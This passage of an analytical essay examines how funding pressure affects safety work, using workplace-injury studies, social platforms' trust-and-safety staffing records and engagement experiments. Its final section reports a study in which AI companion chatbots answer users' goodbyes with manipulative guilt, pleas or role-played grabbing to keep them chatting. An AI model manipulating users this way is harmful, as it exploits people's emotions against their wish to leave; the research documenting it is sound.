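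Buyouts change much more than earnings targets, however. Executives also described closer monitoring and a return to the company's core business, either of which could prevent injuries without any change in investors' patience. Cohn and colleagues found no improvement after buyouts of companies that were already private. This is consistent with relief from quarterly forecasts being the main cause, but the sample was small enough that the study could have missed a real effect.

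Scrutiny from stock analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found that injury rates were lower at companies covered by more analysts, especially local ones, and that managers of these companies were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts can set targets that encourage poor safety, but they can also notice a poor safety record. A venture investor on a startup's board could do both.

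Who owns the shares may also matter. The Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) reported preliminary evidence that injuries fell about two years after companies adopted an employee stock ownership plan. Startup staff often own shares too, but the employee-owners in this study were themselves at risk of injury, whereas an engineer with shares in Quillon gains from its growth and is unlikely to be harmed by its chatbot.

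### Do safer companies last longer?

Cohn and Wardlaw's results on company value suggest that safety benefits companies financially in the long run. But *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell and colleagues, 2020), which followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years, found that those with safe workplaces were generally less likely to survive and lasted for less time.

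Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. The researchers measured safety by claims for injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least three days or seemed likely to cause permanent disability. They counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. They controlled for industry, growth, staff turnover and output per worker, though they had only proxies for some of these.

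These controls matter because an organisation that stays open longer has more time in which someone can get hurt, and a busy one has more people at risk. Without the controls, either fact could make injuries appear to help survival. The result makes it harder to argue that market competition reliably eliminates unsafe employers. It doesn't prove that cutting safety spending keeps a company alive, because the researchers couldn't observe why organisations with claims lasted longer.

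Large, old organisations, which could most easily have afforded to be safe, benefited most from having claims. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claims costs were more likely to threaten the survival of young, small or fast-growing companies, as Rosbach notes in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*. This complicates the prediction that companies with little to lose will take the least care, because even a moderately expensive accident can ruin a small company.

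The findings on survival and value can both be true, because a company can lose value for years without closing, and because Cohn and Wardlaw studied only listed companies, while most businesses in any state are small and private. The difference between the findings still matters for startups, whose managers are likely to worry about survival first.

### Few studies of venture-backed companies

Few studies use comparable methods to test whether venture capital changes how often a company suffers a data breach, breaks safety rules, recalls a product or commits fraud. The studies of listed companies above are therefore indirect evidence about venture-backed companies. One obstacle is that researchers can't see when a private company is short of cash. Another is that one injury in a tiny workplace produces an extremely high injury rate, while most tiny workplaces have no injuries. For this reason,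 Cohn and colleagues excluded workplaces with fewer than 100 employees from their main buyout analysis, which would have ruled out a typical seed-stage startup.

Investors also choose which startups to fund. If venture-backed companies had more data breaches than others, the cause could be pressure from investors to grow, or investors' preference for companies that are growing fast and hold a lot of data. A company with good security staff may also detect breaches that a careless one would miss. A convincing study would need an event that gave money to some startups but not to similar ones, as the tax holiday did for listed companies.

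The buyout results are a poor substitute for evidence on venture-backed startups. A private equity firm controls an established business and can choose to accept lower earnings for a while. A startup has growth targets to meet and a deadline for raising its next round, even though it has no quarterly forecast.

### From workplace injuries to harm from AI

Shortage of cash and pressure to hit a target probably affect safety at AI startups too, since neither depends on machinery or physical danger.

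The incentives differ because workplace injuries hurt a company's own staff, who can often see the danger, demand higher pay for it, complain to a regulator or leave. Most American employers also pay for injury insurance, which is more expensive for companies with a bad record. A child who gets harmful advice from Quillon's chatbot isn't paid to accept the risk, and the advice doesn't automatically raise anyone's premium. Pressure to cut costs could therefore do more damage at an AI company than at a factory.

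Pollution is a closer comparison than staff injuries, because it harms people outside the company. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues, which found that American companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecasts than when they were far above or below them. This suggests that pressure to meet forecasts can harm outsiders as well as staff. The effect is about the same size as the effect on injuries, so it doesn't show that companies treat outsiders much worse.

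Injury records are imperfect as well. Comparisons with insurance claims raised concerns that the federal survey used by Cohn and Wardlaw missed some cases, and the federal government worked with several states to investigate from 2009 to 2011, according to the Oregon Department of Consumer and Business Services. Researchers can still use incomplete records to compare companies over time. But most AI startups have no common definition of an injury to a user and don't have to count every one. Someone harmed by following a chatbot's bad medical advice may never learn that the advice was the cause.

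The size of the effects also can't be applied directly to startups. Listed companies' cash changes fairly little, whereas a funding round can multiply what a startup has in the bank. If a Series A round brought in three times a startup's existing assets, that would be about 20 of Cohn and Wardlaw's standard deviations. At 8.4% fewer injuries per standard deviation, injuries would fall by more than 100%, which is impossible. Their estimates support the view that a shortage of cash makes companies less safe, but we can't use them to estimate how much safer a startup becomes when it raises a round, particularly if the round also commits it to rapid growth.

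## How social platforms staffed trust and safety as they grew

Social platforms resemble AI startups more than factories do, because many of them grew on venture capital and the people they harm are mostly users rather than staff. Their staffing records may show whether young companies hire safety staff once they have money or only when something forces them to.

The most useful figures come from five companies' answers to US senators after a January 2024 hearing on online child sexual exploitation. The senators asked for each company's users, revenue, safety budget and safety staff in each year from 2019 to 2023. Snap, which runs Snapchat, gave yearly figures for all four. Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, gave its staff and budgets but withheld its revenue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave scattered totals. TikTok and X Corp., which runs X (formerly Twitter),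 disclosed less. All five were under political pressure and had good reason to count their safety staff and spending generously.

### Twitter and Zoom before they had teams

Twitter started in 2006 and had raised roughly $20 million by late 2008, when it hired Del Harvey to deal with abuse. She was its 25th employee, according to The Loop's *Meet Del Harvey, Twitter’s VP of Trust and Safety* (2014). Harvey told Xconomy that she asked the founders how they planned to handle spam, and that Biz Stone doubted it would ever be a problem because users choose whom to follow.

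Del Harvey tackled spam at Twitter alone at first, but two and a half years later she led a fast-growing team, according to Adweek's *Twitter’s Del Harvey On The Evolution Of Spam*. The team grew to nearly 40 people and then, Harvey says in *Meet the Woman Who Keeps Scammers Off Twitter*, to more than 45. By then, users were posting 500 million tweets a day, or about 11 million per team member. She relied mainly on users' reports and automated filters.

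For years, Twitter's top lawyer was also responsible for safety. Alexander Macgillivray was general counsel and head of trust and safety, public policy, communications and corporate development, according to Just Security's *Alexander Macgillivray*. In November 2017, four years after Twitter listed on the stock market, its acting general counsel still oversaw trust and safety, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Sean Edgett, Acting General Counsel, Twitter*. Lawyers have no target for new users, which may protect safety work from pressure to grow, but they may also care most about harms that could end in court.

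Harvey told Fortune (2019) that Twitter used to respond to each new kind of abuse by writing a rule and doing little else. By 2019, the company was using machine learning to look for abuse before anyone reported it. It had also begun to judge reviewers on how well they handled complaints instead of how many they handled. Judging them by volume had given them a reason to neglect quality, a problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

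Zoom, the video-meeting company, went even longer without a dedicated trust and safety team. It started in 2011 and went public in 2019, but in early 2020 a customer support specialist still handled most abuse reports, with a manager helping on complex cases. Until then, Zoom had sold mainly to businesses, and most reports came from organisers of sex and drug parties who wanted Zoom to ban their competitors. *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, by Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, describes what happened next from inside the company.

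Zoom's daily meeting participants peaked at about 10 million in December 2019 and 200 million in March 2020, after the pandemic sent schools and churches online. Intruders began to disrupt lessons and services with hateful or illegal material, and reports arrived faster than staff could read them. Zoom stopped work on new features for 90 days to concentrate on privacy, safety and security. In May 2020 it created a separate trust and safety team under an experienced lawyer. More than half of the first members were new to the work because Zoom had borrowed them from departments such as marketing and customer support. Two years later, the team had 27 core staff and about 35 specialists in other departments, and an outside firm supplied some of the reviewers.

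Zoom was profitable before the pandemic, so lack of money doesn't explain why it waited to build a trust and safety team. It had received few abuse reports and believed it was coping with them. The 90-day freeze was expensive, but Zoom could afford it far more easily than a startup with a short runway. Maxim and colleagues conclude from conversations with other companies that trust and safety teams are "most often born in a crisis".

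### Facebook and YouTube hire by the thousand

Facebook had been a listed company for five years when it began its largest expansion of safety staff. Meta (2024) told the Senate that it doubled the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to 20,000 by 2018. The total reached 35,000 by 2020 and more than 40,000 by 2022. These figures include engineers and security experts as well as content reviewers, and Meta doesn't separate employees from contractors.

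In May 2017, after users had broadcast killings live, Facebook promised to add 3,000 reviewers to its existing 4,500. That autumn, Congress questioned the company about Russian posts and advertisements aimed at American voters, and Facebook promised to double its safety and security staff. A German law threatening fines of up to €50 million for leaving illegal posts online had taken effect on 1 October. Facebook was earning more than $4 billion in profit each quarter at the time. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, warned investors that the extra security spending would significantly reduce profits, so the company didn't expect the spending to pay for itself soon.

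YouTube, which Google had bought in 2006, faced a more direct threat to its income. In March 2017, large companies including AT&T and Johnson & Johnson suspended advertising after the press reported that ads were appearing beside extremist videos. In November, Mars, Adidas and others withdrew because ads were running on videos of children that had attracted sexual comments. On 4 December, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, announced that in 2018 Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules.

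Advertisers probably influenced that decision, but they were reacting to news reports that also embarrassed YouTube directly. The July 2020 boycott of Facebook, which more than 1,000 advertisers joined, can't have caused the company's rise to 35,000 people working on security, because Zuckerberg had already given that number in October 2019. It could have contributed to the later rise to 40,000. But Facebook's revenue kept growing during the boycott, because millions of small advertisers didn't take part.

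### Discord, Snap and Bluesky

Discord's figures come from a period when it was a private company raising large sums from investors. Its chief executive said at the hearing that the company began in 2015 (National Center on Sexual Exploitation, *Section 230 Jan 31 Hearing Quotes*). The table gives Discord's costs for staff and safety software, from its *Questions for the Record* (2024), and Snap's figures, from *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024). The last two columns are calculated from Snap's figures, and the final one counts both employees and contractors.

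| Year | Discord: safety employees | Discord: safety spending | Snap: safety employees | Snap: safety contractors | Snap: safety spending | Snap: share of revenue | Snap: safety staff per million daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 | $3.6 million | 79 | 684 | $39 million | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 37 | $8.3 million | 99 | 1,119 | $54 million | 2.2% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 81 | $33.7 million | 148 | 2,903 | $131 million | 3.2% | 10.2 |
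| 2022 | 79 | $54.7 million | 124 | 2,469 | $164 million | 3.6% | 7.3 |
| 2023 | 90 | $89.6 million | 163 | 2,063 | $135 million | 2.9% | 5.6 |

Discord's safety spending rose 25-fold in four years, but its safety team only quadrupled. Much of the money went to software, whose cost rose from $1.2 million in 2019 to $60 million in 2023. Discord also increased its outside agents from 10 to about 250. Spending more than doubled after 2021 while the number of employees levelled off, so headcount alone understates the growth in Discord's safety effort. The table also leaves out about 75 people in other departments who contributed to safety in 2023, at a cost of $30.8 million.

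Discord's safety spending rose fastest in 2021, when it quadrupled. That year Discord bought Sentropy, a startup that made moderation software, and in September it raised $500 million, after raising $200 million in 2020. This pattern fits the view that companies spend more on safety when they can afford to. But the pandemic had also brought Discord many new users, and because the company doesn't publish yearly user numbers, outsiders can't tell whether it spent more per user.

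Even then, Discord said its resources were limited and called itself a "mid-sized company" that had to set priorities. When senators asked why it didn't monitor livestreams for sexual abuse, as YouTube, TikTok and Twitch did, Discord replied that its streams reach only members of a particular community and that monitoring them would take resources from other child-safety work. The 2021 round alone brought in more than five times what Discord spent on safety in 2023, so it could have spent more.

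Snap, which listed in 2017, has the most complete figures. In 2021, its revenue rose by 64%, its safety spending by 143% and its daily users by 22%. The number of safety staff per user doubled, mostly because Snap added nearly 1,800 contractors. In 2023, revenue was flat and safety spending fell by 18%, even though daily users rose by 13%. Between 2021 and 2023, Snap cut 840 contractors and added 15 employees. Snap seems to have made most of its staffing changes through contractors, both when it expanded and when it cut back, perhaps because a company can expand or end an outside contract without hiring or dismissing anyone itself.

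Snap's record therefore fits the argument about available cash quite well. Users weren't necessarily less safe in 2023, because better software may have replaced some reviewers. The rise may also have had other causes, such as the criticism Snap faced in 2021 from parents and journalists over teenagers who had died after buying counterfeit pills from dealers on the app.

Bluesky, the youngest platform here, began as a project inside Twitter, became a separate company in 2021 and opened to the public in February 2024. It announced a $15 million Series A in October 2024, and after the US presidential election two weeks later, millions of people joined, many of them from X. Bluesky grew from about 3 million users at the start of 2024 to 26 million at the end. User reports rose from 358,000 in 2023 to about 6.5 million in 2024. In November 2024, it began to expand from 25 moderators to 100. The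 company had only about 20 employees, so outside firms must have supplied nearly all of the moderators. The funding and the new users arrived almost together, so either could explain the hiring. However, Bluesky had very little revenue and couldn't have paid for the extra moderators for long without investors.

### Cuts at X and a retreat at Meta

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion and later renamed it X. The purchase left the company with about $13 billion of debt. It had already run an operating loss of $472 million in the first half of that year, according to X Corp.'s *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024). Musk dismissed about half of all staff within eight days.

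Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published X's own figures for its staff cuts in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. X's trust and safety staff fell by a third worldwide, and its safety engineers by 80%. The number of directly employed moderators fell by more than half.

The cuts are consistent with Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that debt makes companies less safe. But Musk had said before the purchase that he wanted fewer restrictions on what people could post, so he might have cut the moderation team even without the debt. These explanations can't be separated by timing, because the company took on the debt the same day Musk bought it.

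Advertisers didn't prevent the cuts either. General Motors suspended its advertising on Twitter the day after Musk's takeover, and several other large companies followed within a week, before or around the time of the dismissals. Musk blamed them for a steep drop in revenue. Losing advertisers gives a company that is short of cash a reason to improve safety, but it also takes away some of the money the company would need to do so.

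X Corp. told the Senate that its enforcement had become stronger. It had automated some of its reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation material, and it suspended 12.4 million accounts in 2023 for breaking its rules on such exploitation, up from 2.3 million in 2022. The increase in suspensions could mean that X had become better at finding abuse or that there was more abuse on the platform. In February 2024, X had about 2,300 people working on trust and safety, or 9.4 per million daily users, compared with 5.6 at Snap and 12.5 at Meta. That was not unusually few for its size, but the ratio counts a contract moderator the same as an engineer, and X had lost most of its safety engineers.

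Comparisons between platforms are also unreliable because staff counts can cover different regions and kinds of work. TikTok (2024) told the Senate that it had more than 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide, including people who weren't moderators, and expected to spend over $2 billion on this work in 2024. A few months earlier, in a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, it had listed 6,125 moderators for the EU alone. The Act requires large platforms to assess risks and publish details of their moderation, but it doesn't set a minimum number of staff. In May 2024 the European Commission said that X's moderation team had shrunk by almost 20% since its first report under the Act.

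Meta's safety spending also fell, from about $6 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, while it dismissed thousands of employees across the company. Meta says around 40,000 people continued to work on safety and security. In January 2025, Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on several political subjects and use automated filters mainly for the most serious violations. It also planned to move its trust and safety teams from California to Texas and elsewhere, but didn't say how many jobs would go. These changes are harder to attribute to a shortage of money, since Meta's revenue rose from $134 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. Zuckerberg said the old system made too many mistakes and restricted too much speech, and he cited the recent election as a cultural turning point. A company can therefore reduce its protections even as its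 revenue grows, if its leaders no longer want them.

### What came before each change

The next table puts these histories together. "Not separated" means that a company counts employees and contractors as one group.

| Platform and start | Funding at the time | Earliest safety staffing on record | Later employees | Later contractors | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2006 | About $20 million of venture capital | One employee, late 2008 | Nearly 40, then more than 45 | Unknown | More users and more spam |
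| Facebook, 2004 | Listed since 2012 | About 10,000 people, 2017 | 20,000 by 2018; 35,000 by 2020; over 40,000 by 2022 | Not separated | Live-streamed killings, Russian election posts, German law |
| YouTube, 2005 | Owned by Google since 2006 | No comparable early figure | More than 10,000 across Google, promised for 2018 | Not separated | Press reports and advertisers' withdrawal |
| Snap, 2011 | Listed since 2017 | 79 employees and 684 contractors, 2019 | 148 in 2021; 163 in 2023 | 2,903 in 2021; 2,063 in 2023 | Fast revenue growth and drug deaths, then flat revenue |
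| Zoom, 2011 | Listed since 2019 | Support staff until a separate team formed in May 2020 | 27, plus about 35 in other departments, 2022 | Unknown | Sudden growth and disrupted meetings |
| Discord, 2015 | $700 million raised in 2020 and 2021 | 22 employees and 10 outside agents, 2019 | 81 in 2021; 90 in 2023 | About 250 in 2023 | New funding and pandemic growth |
| Bluesky, 2021 | $15 million Series A, October 2024 | 25 moderators, 2024 | Unknown | Up to 100 moderators | New funding, then a surge of users |
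| X after the takeover, 2022 | Private, with about $13 billion of debt | Twitter's existing teams | A third fewer by 2023; about 2,300 in February 2024 | Not separated | New owner, debt and advertisers' withdrawal |

Available cash explains the size of these teams better than it explains when companies expanded them. Twitter couldn't have hired thousands of moderators in 2008, and Snap cut its safety spending when its revenue stopped growing. But Zoom and Facebook had plenty of money before they expanded their teams. Cash seems to limit how much companies can spend on safety, and they often spend much less than that until they have another reason to spend more.

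Scandals often supplied that reason, but their influence is easy to exaggerate. Large platforms make news for some harm almost every month, so a researcher can find a scandal before nearly any hiring decision. A fair test would also include scandals that changed little. Twitter's chief executive admitted in an internal memo in February 2015 that the company had dealt badly with abuse for years. Discord's safety team shrank by two people in 2022, even though the gunman in a mass shooting in Buffalo that May had used the service to plan his attack. Discord's safety spending rose by 62% that year, however, so the result can depend on whether researchers measure staff or spending.

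Advertisers can pressure only companies that depend on them. Discord earned most of its money from subscriptions, Zoom charged customers for its service, and Bluesky carried no advertising, yet all three expanded their safety work. The evidence that advertisers influence safety work comes mainly from YouTube. An AI startup that sells subscriptions would face different pressure, because its customers would have to notice the harm and cancel individually.

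New laws seem to have affected procedures more than headcounts. Headcounts at Discord and Snap rose most steeply in 2021, before the Digital Services Act imposed any duties. Lawmakers had proposed the Act in December 2020, so some companies may have prepared early. When it took effect, Discord added new ways to report illegal content and appeal against its decisions, and Snap appointed compliance officers. Regulators can also influence young companies. In 2014, when Snap was three years old and still private, it agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission to run a privacy programme that includes reviewing features before launch. Snap says it later extended these reviews to safety.

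User growth complicates all four explanations because it brings revenue and investment, but also more abuse, press attention and government interest. A company that kept the same number of safety staff per user would hire quickly during a boom even if its priorities never changed. Only Snap published enough yearly data to adjust for user growth, and its safety staffing per user rose and then fell by almost half.

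Announcements can also mislead about timing. X announced plans for a centre in Austin with 100 trust and safety agents days before its chief executive appeared at the Senate hearing. Discord announced a tool that warns teenagers about possible grooming on 6 February 2024, less than a week after the hearing. The hearing may have affected when the companies made these announcements, but Discord developed its tool with Thorn, a child-safety charity, and must have started well before February.

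### Costs that arrive years later

The strongest financial reason to invest in safety may be a penalty that comes long after the decisions that led to it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew about harm to teenagers from Instagram, and 29 states sued the company in 2023. Eight days after the trial began in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, according to *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026). The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

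MLex (2026) reports that Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion, plus another $5 billion if other major platforms accept similar safety measures. The minimum comes to $1.21 billion a year, which is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue but almost a quarter of what it spent on safety and security in 2023. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable in a separate case that could cost it up to $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

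The required product changes may cost Meta more than the payments. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them, answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and accept an independent auditor. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that the daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms.

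The conditional money in Meta's settlement with the states is due only if YouTube and TikTok both adopt comparable protections and together pay the same amount (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Neither had publicly agreed when Meta settled. These terms reflect the risk that a company may lose users by being careful alone, as in the racing models.

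This penalty would have come too late to matter much to a venture investor. Facebook's early backers could sell their shares after the company listed in 2012, 14 years before the settlement. An investor who demands a 20% annual return would treat a dollar of cost 14 years away as worth about eight cents today. Early investors could still have reason to care if buyers expected lawsuits and paid less for the shares. But those buyers would have had to foresee the harm, and in 2012 few people were predicting a multibillion-dollar settlement over teenagers' use of Instagram.

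### Platforms that left few records

All of these platforms grew large or attracted unusual attention, so they are a poor sample of startups. The Senate summoned five companies partly because so many children used their products. Secret, an app for anonymous posts that launched in 2014 and raised about $35 million, had closed in 2015 after complaints about bullying. Yik Yak, another anonymous app, raised more than $70 million and closed in 2017. Neither left a yearly record of safety staff and spending, as Snap did.

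Studying only the platforms that survived could mislead in either direction. Early neglect of safety would look less dangerous than it is if it helped destroy many young platforms, and early safety spending would look more affordable than it is if other startups hired moderators early and ran out of money before they found enough users. Twitter survived with one safety employee, but nobody knows how many platforms with the same staffing failed.

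## Experiments on whether protecting users costs growth

Growth targets compete with safety work only if protecting users lowers the numbers that investors watch. Platform histories can't show whether it does, because companies often changed their safety work while their owners, products or user numbers were also changing. An experiment can isolate the effect by giving a protection to randomly chosen users and withholding it from others. In several such experiments, people used the platform less in the first weeks of a protection. In the few cases where a company kept measuring for months or years, use sometimes recovered and ended up higher than it would have been without the protection.

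### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter ads, who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid any post or comment that more than 30% of people were predicted to find toxic, meaning rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7% of the posts and comments these users would have seen and cut the average toxicity of the text by 73%.

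As a result, they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The effect on an index of nine measures, including clicks, posts and time spent, was small, at 0.054 standard deviations. At 2022 advertising prices, the Facebook ads they didn't see were worth about 1.5 cents per user per day.

Users also spent 1.8 minutes more each day on related websites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't may therefore lose some of its users' time to them, as the racing models assume. But the protected users' own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, people would probably write fewer of them. The experiment can't measure how that would affect use across the platform, because it included only 742 people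 out of billions of users.

People don't necessarily enjoy what keeps them on a site. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that people wanted more money to read additional hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones. Posts that were only profane made no clear difference to the payment they asked for.

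*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that Facebook's own tests had already shown that reducing harmful content could reduce use of the site. The company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and ranked those posts lower. Users saw less harmful content but opened Facebook less often, according to the technology site Input. SFist (2020) quotes an internal memo: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." Facebook then chose a version that demoted harmful posts less severely.

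Another internal memo, made public in 2021, describes a similar choice. In April 2020, Facebook employees proposed that the ranking system stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing, because these were often false or divisive. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote that Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was the company's main measure of activity such as comments and shares. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook did stop using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

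Changing the whole feed can reduce engagement without protecting anyone. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, possibly because the usual ranking also filters out some junk. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, in which random posts replaced the ranked feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite it as evidence that ranking increases both engagement and exposure to uncivil content. Few companies would choose a random feed, so these results are weak evidence of how much engagement a narrower safeguard would lose. Northwestern University (2026) reports on a two-month experiment in which a more diverse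 feed reduced exposure to toxic content while users enjoyed the platform as much as before. But investors are more likely to ask about time spent or ads seen than about enjoyment.

### When long tests contradict short ones

The best evidence that protecting users can help growth comes from inside Meta. *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024) describes experiments in which Meta researchers withheld protections against harmful content from some users for at least two years. Many of these users became less active or left, while those with the strongest protections became more active over time. Ellingson had led Facebook and Instagram teams working on problems such as voter suppression. The article doesn't give the number of users or the size of the effects.

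*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures for what appears to be one of these experiments. The paper draws on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, and collects several cases in which an early result later reversed. In the table below, an impression is one post shown to one user.

| Company | What it changed for the test group | Early result | Later result |
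|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Removed some of the rules that rank low-quality posts lower | About 0.4% more impressions after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube | Ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
| Facebook | Sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
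| Bing | Deliberately made search results worse | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

At Facebook, most of the effect came from two rules against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show ads. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that junk drives people away than that protecting them from serious harm keeps them. Companies can't ethically withhold child-safety work to find out whether it increases or reduces growth. Meta says that in another kind of test it delays action against a small sample of rule-breaking posts for up to seven days, but never for severe violations such as child exploitation.

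Short and long tests disagree partly because people react to a single post faster than they change their habits. Someone can click on clickbait today, feel cheated and still return tomorrow, but may stop opening the app after months of it. Participants in the workshop reported that a ranking change on a social media platform takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily users.

Suppose Quillon adds a filter that immediately cuts use by 0.5% because it blocks answers some children liked. The filter also reassures parents, which eventually raises use by 1%. If half of that gain arrives in the first month and half of the remainder in each later month, the gain after *t* months is 1% × (1 − ½^*t*). After two weeks the gain is only 0.3%, so use is still 0.2% below where it started. Use returns to its starting level after a month and is nearly 0.5% above it after six months. A manager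 who checks the figures after two weeks would remove a filter that was going to help the company grow.

Companies usually check early whether protecting users slows growth. Experiments at online platforms typically last between three days and three months, and an older survey of 13 organisations found that most ran for two weeks or less. Short tests can miss the people a protection would help most, because they include many heavy users and leave out anyone who doesn't visit during the test, such as a teenager who has already quit after months of abuse.

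Sigerson and colleagues nonetheless think such reversals are rare. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers couldn't find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Published cases probably exaggerate how common reversals are, because surprising results attract more attention. The specialists considered reversals more common for changes to content quality, as well as for pricing and games that charge players too aggressively. Safety teams therefore have some reason to ask for a longer test, although a protection that loses users at first may well go on losing them.

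### What a startup can afford to measure

A two-year experiment like Facebook's would outlast the 18 months of runway Quillon's seed round provides. Even a six-month test may be too slow if the founders have to show investors growth in the spring. A protection that cuts use now and increases it next year would make the next round harder to raise, and if that round fails, Quillon won't survive to benefit. The founders could understand this and still be right, from the company's point of view, to act on the early figures.

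Small companies also have too few users to detect most of these effects. Suppose Quillon has 20,000 users, of whom 30% open the chatbot on a given day, and gives half of them the filter. By the usual statistical standards, it could reliably detect only a change in daily use of about 6% or more. To detect a change of 0.4%, the size of Facebook's effect after one month, it would need about 2.3 million users in each group. Combining several weeks of data would lower that number, but it would still be far more than Quillon has.

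This could favour safety. If Quillon can't detect a small loss, neither can its investors, and the founders may decide to keep the filter on principle. But the founders can't show a later gain either, so when an investor asks for proof that a safeguard is good for business, the best they can offer is evidence from much larger companies with different products.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

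Some AI companies face a more direct choice between increasing use and protecting users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app. Two researchers judged whether each reply was a manipulative attempt to keep the user from leaving, for example by implying that the chatbot would suffer.

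Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies did so: 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. At the time, the app carried no ads and sold no premium features.

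One exception is weak evidence that the need for revenue causes the manipulation. Among the other five apps, Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate, while Replika carried none and had more than twice that rate. The audit also can't show whether the companies wanted these replies. A chatbot playing a jealous lover may produce them without anyone having asked for them, and the company may only have allowed them.

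De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep users chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept participants longer than the neutral farewell, for 42 to 63 seconds on average.

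Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A growth metric such as messages per user would count these repeated goodbyes as engagement. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a close bond with the chatbot.

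The researchers then tested whether such replies might later drive customers away. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary app and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat experiment | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Promise of one more thing | 98 seconds | 43 |
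| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |

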